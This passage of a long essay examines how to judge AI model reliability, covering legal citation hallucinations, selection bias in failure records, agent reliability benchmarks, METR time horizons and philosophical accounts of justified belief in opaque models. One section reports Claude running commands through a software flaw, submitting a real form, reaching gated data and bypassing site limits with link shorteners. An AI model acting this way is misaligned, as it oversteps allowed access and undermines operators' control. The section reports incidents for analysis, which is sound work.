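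Software made for lawyers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Many such products search a legal database first and give the model the documents they find. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for these tools. Current versions may do better, but Charlotin also lists decisions from April 2026 in which lawyers had used products from established legal publishers.

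Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put Charlotin's count of known cases at 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026, the count had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software company.

These figures don't show that models have become less reliable, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and others prepared with AI. If three times as many filings used AI and each were half as likely to contain an invented case, the count would still rise by 50%. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for false citations, but the database leaves out any that nobody noticed and generally those that no court discussed.

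The count also mixes very different users. Of the 50 most recent entries in a May 2026 copy, 28 involved people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a case. A law firm that wants to know its own risk needs its own figures, which it can get by looking up every citation before filing and recording how many the model produced and how many were false.

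## What past failures imply about the models in use today

Developers have since replaced many of the models that missed sepsis or invented legal citations. Experts may still take those failures as a reason to distrust the replacements. In full, the argument is:

1. Earlier models were often unreliable in use.
2. Today's model belongs to the same relevant class.
3. The causes of the earlier failures persist.
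4. So today's model is probably unreliable too.

The argument from past failures is inductive, so its conclusion could be false even if every premise were true. Even if earlier models were often unreliable, it doesn't follow that today's models probably are. If 30% of earlier models were unreliable and an expert knows nothing else about a current model, there is a 30% chance that it is unreliable. That is a good reason to test the model, but it is still more likely to be reliable than not.

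Much of the record also concerns misleading tests rather than useless models. When Kapoor and Narayanan removed the leakage from four studies of civil war, the complex models still did about as well as logistic regression. The record therefore gives experts more reason to doubt a developer's published score than a good result on their own cases.

### How selective reporting distorts the record

Nobody has a list of all the models people have used and how well each one worked. The lists that exist mostly collect failures. Charlotin's database contains filings with invented citations but not filings in which every citation was real. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes public repositories of AI incidents as a way to avoid repeating those incidents. The repositories are useful for that, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they leave out the occasions when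 nothing went wrong.

This kind of selection can make models look much worse than they are. Suppose hospitals use 100 models, of which 10 fail badly. If researchers publish studies of 8 of the failures but only 12 of the 90 models that work, the failure rate in the literature will be 40%, four times the true rate.

Other kinds of selection also hide failures. Developers choose which of their own results to publish, and errors that nobody notices go unreported. Outsiders may also see only part of the evidence. For example, the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions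 about risk, but readers can't check them against the redacted evidence.

These distortions push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel out. A better record starts from a list of cases drawn up before the results were known, as in the protein-folding contest CASP. Patel and colleagues' review of Epic's prediction tools is the next best kind of record, because it gathered outside studies whether their results were good or bad, but hospitals with unremarkable results may never have written them up.

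### Which earlier models are relevant

Every model belongs to many classes, and some classes have been more reliable than others. For example, version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, used in an intensive care unit, is a machine learning model, a sepsis model and an Epic product. In outside tests, sepsis models have ranged from slightly worse than guessing to excellent. Version 2 did well at four health systems, but at Mass General Brigham it did clearly worse in intensive care than in the emergency department.

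Statisticians call this the reference class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which good statistics exist, which here would be version 2 in intensive care. But narrow classes contain few cases, and sometimes the rule doesn't settle which of two classes to use. A hospital might know how version 2 performed in other hospitals' intensive care units and in its own emergency department, and neither class contains the other.

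An estimate of a model's reliability can vary greatly with the past tasks it is based on. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions, succeeded at real work inside the company. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Someone who needs inference code and relies on the 46% figure will expect nearly twice the success rate the agents achieved on such tasks.

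Comparisons between models and experts can also depend on which group of people is considered. Hatherley (2025) points out in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that a model may be more reliable than doctors across a whole population but less reliable for one community or group of patients. There may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons to the others.

A close counterpart in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, is the generality problem. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In 1998, the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman objected that any particular process belongs to many types. If someone looks out of a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree outside, the process is an example of seeing, of recognising trees and of looking through glass on a sunny day. These types are not equally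 reliable, so reliabilists can't determine whether the belief is justified until they specify which type matters.

Making the type as narrow as possible doesn't solve the problem. A type that includes only this one belief is 100% reliable if the belief is true and 0% reliable if it is false, so every lucky guess would count as justified.

### Measuring reliability over similar cases

In 2022, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman suggested that the process can stay as broad as "believing what this model outputs", but that we should judge its reliability only on cases similar to the one at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* calls this local reliability, as opposed to global reliability across all or many uses of a process.

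Buijsman argues that almost any model is unreliable if every possible input counts. In a 2019 experiment, an image classifier made no mistakes on vehicles in typical positions but misclassified 97% of possible poses, and it labelled an overturned school bus as a snowplough. Most users of such a classifier will seldom give it an image of an overturned bus.

Two restrictions define the range:

- **Similar outputs.** The range includes cases in which the model gives the same kind of answer, and cases in which it should have given that answer but didn't.
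- **Similar inputs.** Among those cases, it includes only inputs that differ from the actual one in fairly small and plausible ways.

If a model labels a 70-year-old's X-ray "pneumonia", for example, the relevant cases are similar patients who received the same label and similar patients whose pneumonia the model missed. Buijsman's example is a program that guessed people's gender from photographs with about 99% accuracy for white men but only 65% for the group on which it did worst. On Buijsman's account, a user could be justified in believing its output about a white man but not about someone in that other group.

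The range must also be reasonably large and not chosen by looking for cases the model gets right. Otherwise, someone who adds numbers when asked to multiply them could claim to be reliable at 2 × 2. Buijsman adds that the reliability must not be accidental, but leaves a full account of what that means to later work.

Deciding which inputs are similar is the hardest part in practice. The altered panda photograph is closer to the original, pixel by pixel, than any other picture of a panda. Buijsman's restriction to plausible changes handles that case fairly well, because such an image almost never occurs unless someone is trying to fool the model. It helps less with two X-rays that look alike to a radiologist but come from scanners that the model can distinguish. When experts can't see which differences affect a model, they should at least test it on every scanner, ward and type of patient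 they plan to use it for, and look at the results for each separately.

Engineers write down the range of conditions in which they claim a system is reliable. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a specified set of operating conditions and documented evidence. Specifying the conditions doesn't determine which ones the claim should cover, but it lets buyers check whether their own cases are included.

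### How an update can void a track record

A product's record may cover an earlier version of the model. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York updates its prostate cancer models every year, according to *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023). Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when experts can't tell why the new version of a model gives a different output from the old one for the same input.

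Models often need updates because they can go out of date as conditions change. But an update that raises average accuracy can still introduce new errors. Suppose the old version was right about 900 of 1,000 patients and the new one is right about 930. If the new version's 70 errors are all among the old version's 100, the update has done no harm. But if the old version was right about all 70 of those patients, a doctor who had learned to rely on the model for such patients will now be misled 70 times.

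Researchers measure this with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. It is 100% in the first case and 92% (830 of 900) in the second. Hatherley cites experiments in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with a model until they had learned when to rely on the new version.

Human experts also change their minds, but Hatherley argues that a colleague can ask them why. This argument is weaker for language models, because they can also give an explanation when asked, although that explanation may not describe what really changed the answer.

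Hatherley thinks testing the new version doesn't fully solve the problem, because what matters is how well the doctor and the model do together. But testing can restore much of what the update took away. A hospital that has kept its old test cases can run both versions on them and have doctors look at the cases where the outputs differ. This works only if the old cases still resemble current patients and the developer did not train the new version on them.

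An update can also make a bad record irrelevant. The first Epic sepsis model performed poorly in Michigan, but that is weak evidence about version 2, which is a different kind of model.

### Whether newer agents behave more reliably

Developers can avoid some causes of past failures, such as leakage, but others will persist because patients, laws and equipment keep changing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined whether newer models are more dependable by testing 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

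The researchers tested each model as an agent on two benchmarks, using 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. GAIA consists of tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information online and combining it with the contents of a file, while τ-bench simulates customer service. The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

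Their reliability score describes how an agent of a given accuracy behaves on four dimensions. It deliberately leaves out how often the agent succeeds.

| Dimension | What it covers | Results for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task go the same way | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a format changes or someone rewords the request | Good with failed tools and new formats, mixed with rewording |
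| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success and separates successes from failures | Better calibration, uneven discrimination |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Fewer violations, most often wrong charges or refunds |

Consistency matters because two agents with 90% accuracy can be very different to work with. If one always succeeds at the same nine tasks in ten, its users can learn which tasks to do themselves. If the other has an independent 90% chance on every attempt, it will complete a given task five times in a row only 59% of the time, and its users can't learn which tasks are safe to give it.

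Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much more than the reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average so that good results elsewhere could not hide a rare disaster.

Part of the difference comes from how reliability is scored. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeded only 16.7% of the time but scored 0.69 out of 1 for reliability, because an agent that nearly always fails is consistent. The most accurate agent succeeded 80% of the time and scored 0.85. Reliability therefore had much less room to rise than accuracy. Compared with the least accurate agent, the most accurate one fell about half as far short of a perfect score on reliability and about a quarter as far short on accuracy. Reliability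 still lags, but by less than the raw increases suggest.

The remaining inconsistency is large enough to matter. For each task, the measure of consistent outcomes is

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five runs with the same result score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. The most accurate agent averaged 0.85, which means that roughly 16% to 23% of tasks had mixed results.

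The final version of the study corrected two mistakes. In the preprint, a task scored zero for consistency unless all five runs agreed, which made agents look less consistent than they were. Agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file in their working directory and on websites that had copied the benchmark. The researchers closed these leaks and added four newer models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7). The overall pattern held, and on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

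Faulty benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks on τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On those tasks, accuracy was higher and the agents' confidence was better calibrated, because agents no longer lost credit for right answers that the benchmark marked wrong.

These results support the claim that some causes of failure persist, but only for a limited set of tasks. With 26 tasks, each one accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. Each benchmark used one set of supporting software, and different software might have made the same models more consistent. As of late November 2026, the tracker had no results for newer models.

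### What time horizons measure

METR's time horizons cover newer models and show much faster progress. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the calculation. Researchers record how long each task takes a human expert, estimate how a model's chance of success changes with that length, and find the length at which the chance is 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest horizons of public models at up to 27 hours, for tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

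A horizon of 27 hours means that the model fails at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 12 hours at 50% success but only about one hour at 80%. METR assumes that each halving of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so these two figures imply a horizon of only about four minutes at 95% success. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows how misleading the 50% figure could be for someone who can tolerate few errors.

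The estimates are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon at 50% success. At the time, METR's collection had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably.

Real work may be harder than benchmark tasks, which developers often choose because a computer can grade them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The true gap could be smaller because, as Naam discusses, some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

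Progress also seems slower where answers are hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

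Still, the horizons are good evidence against applying the old record to short, checkable tasks. In March 2025 the best model completed one-hour programming tasks half the time, and the best models now reach that rate on much longer tasks. People may not notice fewer failures, though, if they start giving models longer and harder tasks.

### Failures without a precedent

Newer models can also fail in ways the older record doesn't cover, because a model that only classifies scans can't submit a form or run a command. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case, in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool.

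Some of the websites whose limits Claude bypassed during internal tests belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

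The cases show that such actions happen but not how often, so they are compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that newer models break fewer rules. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that unreliability still hampered the use of even leading agents in many contexts. Models have improved since then, but the October cases suggest that an organisation should limit what an agent can do as well as measure how often it succeeds.

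### Combining the record with a local test

*Beyond transparency* (2025), a philosophical paper on algorithms, defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs in most cases, so a track record is evidence of reliability but not the same thing. An expert can also get evidence by testing a model on their own cases. A simple way to combine this test with other models' records is to treat the records as a number of imaginary test cases added to the real ones.

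Suppose the record of similar models suggests an accuracy of 60%, and an expert gives it the weight of ten cases, six of them correct. The expert then tests today's model on 200 local cases, and it gets 190 right. The new estimate is

(6 + 190) / (10 + 200) = 196 / 210 ≈ 93%.

The expert's Bayesian prior is a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4. After the test, there is a 95% chance that the model's true accuracy on such cases is between about 90% and 96%.

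The more the earlier models differed in accuracy, the less weight their record should get. If their true accuracy varied around 60% with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, the record should count as much as ten cases. If the standard deviation was about 5 points, it should count as much as 100 cases.

| Local test | Estimate if the record has the weight of 10 cases | Estimate if it has the weight of 100 cases |
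|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 19 of 20 correct | 83% | 66% |
| 190 of 200 correct | 93% | 83% |
| 950 of 1,000 correct | 95% | 92% |

Past failures would justify distrusting a model that did well on a local test of 200 cases only if nearly all past models had been about equally bad. The actual record is much more mixed, and includes sepsis models that did little better than guessing and others that worked well in a new state five years later. It deserves little weight against a good local test, provided that the test has no leakage and its cases come from the population the expert will use the model on.

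After a model is updated, its old test results count for less. If the expert gives each of the 200 old cases a tenth of the weight of a new one, they count as 20 cases, 19 of them correct, and the estimate falls from 93% to 83%.

The record also matters more for cases the test barely covered. If only two of the 200 patients had a certain rare disease and the model diagnosed both correctly, the estimate for that disease is (6 + 2) / (10 + 2), or 67%, assuming the same starting record. The test provides no direct evidence about a scanner the hospital buys next year. A lawyer who asks a language model a new kind of question every day usually lacks direct evidence too, because no local test covers most of the questions.

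## What justifies believing the output of a model nobody fully understands

A good local test shows how often a model is right about cases like the expert's own, but not how it reached any particular answer. Even the developers of a large neural network don't fully know that. Philosophers disagree about what could justify an expert in believing an answer that nobody can fully explain.

### Epistemic opacity

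In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the parts that bear on whether its result deserves belief. He contrasted such processes with mathematical proofs, which a mathematician can go through line by line to see which steps the conclusion depends on. Nobody can do that with all the calculations behind a computer's result.

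Under this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a time, so a model can be more opaque to a doctor than to its developer. Opacity is also very common, because a process is opaque to anyone who doesn't understand even one element of it. An ordinary blood test, for example, is opaque to most of the doctors who order it. Opacity alone therefore can't make a belief unjustified, unless doctors are wrong to believe most of their lab results.

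Neural networks are opaque even though, as Duede (2022) points out in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, developers can read every number in a trained network. They can't translate those numbers into general rules about, say, lungs and infections, which would tell them when the network will fail.

### The case for transparency

On the transparency view, people are justified in believing an output if someone has shown them how the model produced it and they have reason to think that account is correct. *Beyond transparency*, which rejects this view, illustrates it with LIME, the explanation tool used in the experiment with wolves and huskies. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and a headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge.

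An explanation can reveal that a model is relying on the wrong thing, such as the marker in the corner of an X-ray, before this causes harm. It can also suggest what to test next. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, BenevolentAI's software identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. A diagram of the software's data showed that the drug blocks a protein that helps the virus enter cells, which gave researchers a reason to study it.

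*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve doctors' understanding of how a system behaves, improve the combined accuracy of doctors and models, and help doctors justify their decisions. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) adds that doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. This matters because an accurate system does no good if doctors won't use it.

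Humphreys considered transparency as a justification but abandoned it. If a computer ran slowly enough, a person could in principle examine each step, but people use computers for their speed. Examining each step of a neural network would help little anyway, because each step is only simple arithmetic.

Explanation tools avoid this problem by summarising, but the summaries can be wrong. Grote and colleagues note that leading tools can disagree with one another and that attackers can fool them. The user therefore needs a reason to rely on the tool as well as the model. If that reason is the tool's good performance in tests, transparency depends on the same kind of evidence it was supposed to replace.

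### Why a faithful explanation can still mislead

Better tools would not remove every problem. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation can still give a false picture of the world. Researchers establish reliability by comparing a model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison shows whether the model's internal workings match the mechanism of the disease.

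In DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 study, the explanations correctly showed that the networks used the left-or-right markers, but displayed those markers in the same way as cloudy lungs. The researchers had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for to tell which feature was spurious.

A test at a new hospital exposed that shortcut, but some shortcuts could go undetected in every such test. Suppose sick patients always lie in a different position from healthy ones during an X-ray. A model that detects posture would then make the same predictions as a model that detects disease, so testing at more hospitals would not distinguish them. The researchers would need an X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture, or an image altered to look like one, and they would have to know something about the disease to make that image.

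A model that predicts every possible case correctly may still work differently from the thing it predicts. One program can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, but an accurate account of the second doesn't explain how the first works.

Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model can justify believing a prediction. They dispute the further inference from "the model uses this feature" to "this feature is part of how the disease works". Their argument is therefore a bigger problem for a biologist looking for a mechanism than for a doctor who only needs a diagnosis. The biologist can still treat the feature's role in the disease as a hypothesis and test it by experiment.

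### Treatments that work without an explanation

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

Plausible explanations have led doctors to do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much surrounding tissue because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. They stopped the trial early because those people were getting more cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.

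London concluded that careful testing matters more than explanation, and called a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". The comparison with drugs is good, but it sets a high standard, since about half of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail there. A model that has done well only on old records has not passed a comparable test, though the electrocardiogram network, which had a randomised trial, came close. A developer may also update a model after its trial, whereas a drug stays the same.

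One of London's own examples shows what explanations can add. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This was true in the records, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the score to decide whom to send home, it would have denied them the care that had kept such patients alive. Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma. A test on past records would not have revealed the danger, and a trial might have revealed it, but only by harming patients.

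### Computational reliabilism

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a different answer, computational reliabilism, which holds that a belief resulting from a reliable computational process is justified even if nobody can follow the process. This applies reliabilism to computers, but Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that Durán and Formanek also expect users to have reasons for thinking the process is reliable.

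Durán and Formanek listed four sources of such reasons: checking the program and its results, testing it under varied conditions, its history of successes and failures in use, and expert knowledge. *Beyond transparency*, a later work by Durán, sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator":

- **Technical performance** includes error rates, the handling of data and how well the model copes with new conditions.
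- **Scientific practice** concerns whether the model's concepts and categories fit established knowledge.
- **Social assessment** includes replication, trials and debate among researchers and the public.

Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It used more than 1,850 identity photographs and reached an AUROC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result wasn't simply overfitting. Despite these good technical indicators, Durán concludes that nobody was justified in believing the network's outputs, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the study connected these with the shape of a face.

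The conclusion about the faces is sensible, but the second indicator could exclude real discoveries. No established theory predicted that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, for example. Durán says that no single indicator is decisive and that the importance of each depends on context, but gives no rule for weighing them. Two experts could therefore apply the account to the same model and disagree. Durán also doubts that the face network would do as well on a larger, more varied set of photographs, which a test could settle.

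Grote and colleagues object more generally that computational reliabilism may presuppose what it sets out to provide. A history of use and the approval of experts are good evidence only if a field already has sound standards for using models. In many fields those standards are in dispute. Lawyers and philosophers disagree, for example, about how much weight judges should give to computer estimates of a defendant's risk.

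Widespread use of a model can look like a history of success even when the model performs poorly. Hundreds of hospitals used the first Epic sepsis model, but it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan. Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's approval is more convincing, such as a silent trial that compares a model's outputs with confirmed diagnoses.

Schmidt and Blatt argue that reliability also depends on the user. Their example is a robot that helps police explore dangerous buildings. When the screen shows "door, 100%", a developer who knows the system's limits will be cautious, but a new user may be certain there is a door. The robot's radiation map currently covers only solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could see a clear map and wrongly conclude that a contaminated laboratory is safe. Whether a user's conclusion from an output is justified therefore depends partly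 on what they know about the system.

Most users can't investigate such limits themselves. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want independent certifiers to examine both the system and its users' training. Developers would have to give the certifiers a list of the main design choices and known problems, so some transparency is still necessary.

### Rare but serious errors

In a 2020 lecture, Humphreys objected that a high success rate isn't enough to make a system reliable, because a few terrible errors can undermine it even if they are too rare to change the rate. Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), gives the example of a face-recognition program with an excellent record that one day identifies an innocent person as a criminal.

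Durán also discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, tried to store a number in a space too small for it. The software had worked on Ariane 4, but the case is weak support for Humphreys because Ariane 5 flew differently, so the earlier flights didn't fairly test the software for its new use.

Durán's reply is that the right response to a serious error depends on its cause:

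- **A random fault** may be bad luck. If the same error recurs when the program runs again under similar conditions, the fault is probably systematic.
- **A change in conditions**, such as people wearing face masks, is a reason to suspend reliance until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program.
- **A wrong indicator**, such as accuracy alone in the case of the criminal faces, should give way to a better one.
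- **A missing indicator** may come to light only through outside scrutiny. NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a patient because prescriptions for the patient's pets were under the owner's name.

The first response barely helps with neural networks. A fixed network usually gives the same output for the same input, so almost all its errors will recur. A language model's answers may vary, but an error that appears in one run out of a hundred is still part of its error rate. The other responses are reasonable, but they mostly cover what to do after an innocent person has come under suspicion, and they don't show that the user was justified in believing the output beforehand.

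Ruling out serious errors in advance takes a great many tests. If a model makes them at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent cases is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

A model that makes serious errors in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of making none in 300 independent cases. A perfect result on 300 cases is therefore still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a serious error rate of up to about 1%. For a hospital that reads 20,000 scans a year, that could mean 200 serious errors annually. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a test with no serious errors is 3 divided by the number of cases, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free cases, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000.

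If one serious error turns up in the 300 cases, the upper limit rises only from about 1% to 1.6%. Humphreys is right that counting errors can miss what matters, which is often the harm the errors do. Suppose a model makes minor errors in 5% of cases and serious ones in 0.1%, and each serious error does 1,000 times as much harm. The serious errors then cause about 95% of the total harm. An expert who made twice as many minor errors but half as many serious ones would do 43% less harm than the model, despite being less accurate.

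One terrible error isn't enough reason to stop relying on a model, though Humphreys seems to suggest it is. Durán worries that such a standard would demand near certainty. The people who would do the work instead also make serious errors, so testers should decide beforehand which errors count as serious, then compare how often the model and the alternative make them.

### Whether trust requires knowledge

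Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, sets a higher standard than reliability, which is that users should trust a model's outputs only if they are in a position to know that those outputs are correct. A justified belief can be true without being knowledge. If a clock stopped at 8:14 and someone happens to look at it at 8:14, that person has good reason to believe the time it shows, but is right only by luck.

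Statistics can support a belief without giving knowledge. Suppose one company runs 80% of a city's buses and an unidentified bus causes a crash. The company is probably responsible, but most people think a court should not hold it liable on that evidence alone. Vandenburgh thinks some accurate models provide only this kind of evidence.

Both beliefs could easily have been false, so they are unsafe, like Pritchard's parachute. A model's output is safe if it would also be correct in similar situations where the model gave the same output. Suppose a model detects COVID-19 well but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for it. The model's correct COVID-19 diagnoses can be safe where SARS is very rare, but not in a hospital with many SARS patients, because a patient with the same result could easily have had SARS.

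Safety requires a model to resist only the attacks that are likely where people use it. Similarly, visitors to an ordinary zoo can know that they are looking at zebras, even though someone could disguise a mule as one.

A model can even use an irrelevant feature and still be safe. Vandenburgh describes one that has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant value y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

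z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. An explanation tool could correctly report that y affected the calculation, but y never changes the answer, which is always right. Evidence that a model uses an odd feature is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that its outputs are unsafe.

The main difficulty, as with Buijsman's account of reliability, is deciding which situations are similar enough to count. Vandenburgh notes that comparing pixels doesn't work, since moving a patient by a few centimetres changes much of the image but hardly changes the medical situation. Some decisions also don't seem to require knowledge. A doctor who thinks there is a 90% chance of a dangerous infection may be right to start treatment before knowing whether the patient has one. Requiring knowledge is more plausible when convicting someone of a crime.

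### Why models are neither instruments nor experts

Duede asks whether scientists can rely on neural networks for the same reasons they rely on other sources. He argues that a good test record isn't enough by itself, because models with equal test scores can behave very differently in use.

Scientists rely on instruments such as telescopes and thermometers because a regular physical process connects the reading with the world, and they don't have to understand that process. Astronomers had no adequate theory of lenses when they first used telescopes, but they could find out by experiment when the instruments worked. A computer simulation instead carries out a procedure that scientists designed from known principles. Nobody designed the rule that a neural network learns, and in Duede's view no direct physical process connects its output with the world.

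Experts are reliable because they have good reasons for what they claim. A physicist can believe a theorem on a mathematician's word because another mathematician can check the proof. Duede argues that even if a network has something like reasons, nobody can inspect them in this way.

Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, perhaps through experiments on the networks themselves, but on grounds that philosophers have yet to work out. Networks may be more like telescopes than this suggests, since a fixed network responds to an image as regularly as the mercury in a thermometer responds to heat. The important difference is that a thermometer measures one quantity, so a few dozen readings can cover its range, but no practical number of scans can cover every combination of patient, disease and scanner. That is a reason to limit a network to uses in which people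 have tested it thoroughly, but it doesn't clearly call for a new kind of justification.

### When reliability is not enough morally

An accurate model can still be wrong to use. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why reliabilism is not enough* that people already treat machine learning as reliabilists would, accepting outputs from methods that seem to work. In high-stakes decisions, Smart and colleagues also want a moral justification, which they think has to come from strong human procedures that form a "wrapper" around the model's outputs.

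Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, treat reliability as a condition for moral justification, because a model that is often wrong can hardly be fair. They also require that the institution has the right to make the decision this way and that the model predicts the right thing. Some models have used health costs as a proxy for health needs. A patient who needs treatment but has little access to it may have low costs, so the model can predict costs accurately and still give that patient too low a priority.

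Huang and Grote place the burden of proof on developers and the institutions that use their models. Someone denied treatment because of a model's output can't be expected to audit the model, but is entitled to assurance that competent people have done so.

The stakes may also affect how much evidence a belief needs. In a well-known example that Schmidt and Blatt discuss, someone finds a long queue at the bank on Friday and remembers that it opens on Saturdays. Memory is good enough if a late deposit would mean only a small fine, but the person should check the opening hours if it would be a disaster. Philosophers disagree about whether higher stakes mean the person no longer knows the bank will be open, or just make it unwise to act on that knowledge. Either way, a test that justifies using a model to sort routine scans may not justify using it to decide who gets surgery.

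### A model that is right because of a shortcut

An invented case shows how these views differ. When patients are too ill to stand, a hospital X-rays them in bed with a portable machine that leaves a mark on the image. The hospital's pneumonia model has learned to flag every image with the mark and no others.

| Where the X-ray took place | Patients | Patients with pneumonia | Patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
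| In bed | 200 | 180 | 200 |
| Standing | 800 | 20 | 0 |

The model is right about 960 of the 1,000 patients, and 90% of its flags are correct. On a simple count of successes, a doctor who sees a flag is justified in believing that the patient has pneumonia, but the doctor could do just as well by noticing that the patient was in bed. If a doctor already suspects pneumonia because the patient is too ill to stand, and then becomes more confident because of the flag, the doctor is counting the same fact twice.

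A faithful explanation would expose this shortcut quickly because the mark is visible, but it might not expose one as hard to see as the cues to race in X-rays. Under computational reliabilism, the model has good technical indicators, and its conflict with medical knowledge becomes clear only when someone discovers the mark. Whether the theory counts belief in the model's output as justified therefore depends on how hard people have looked for shortcuts.

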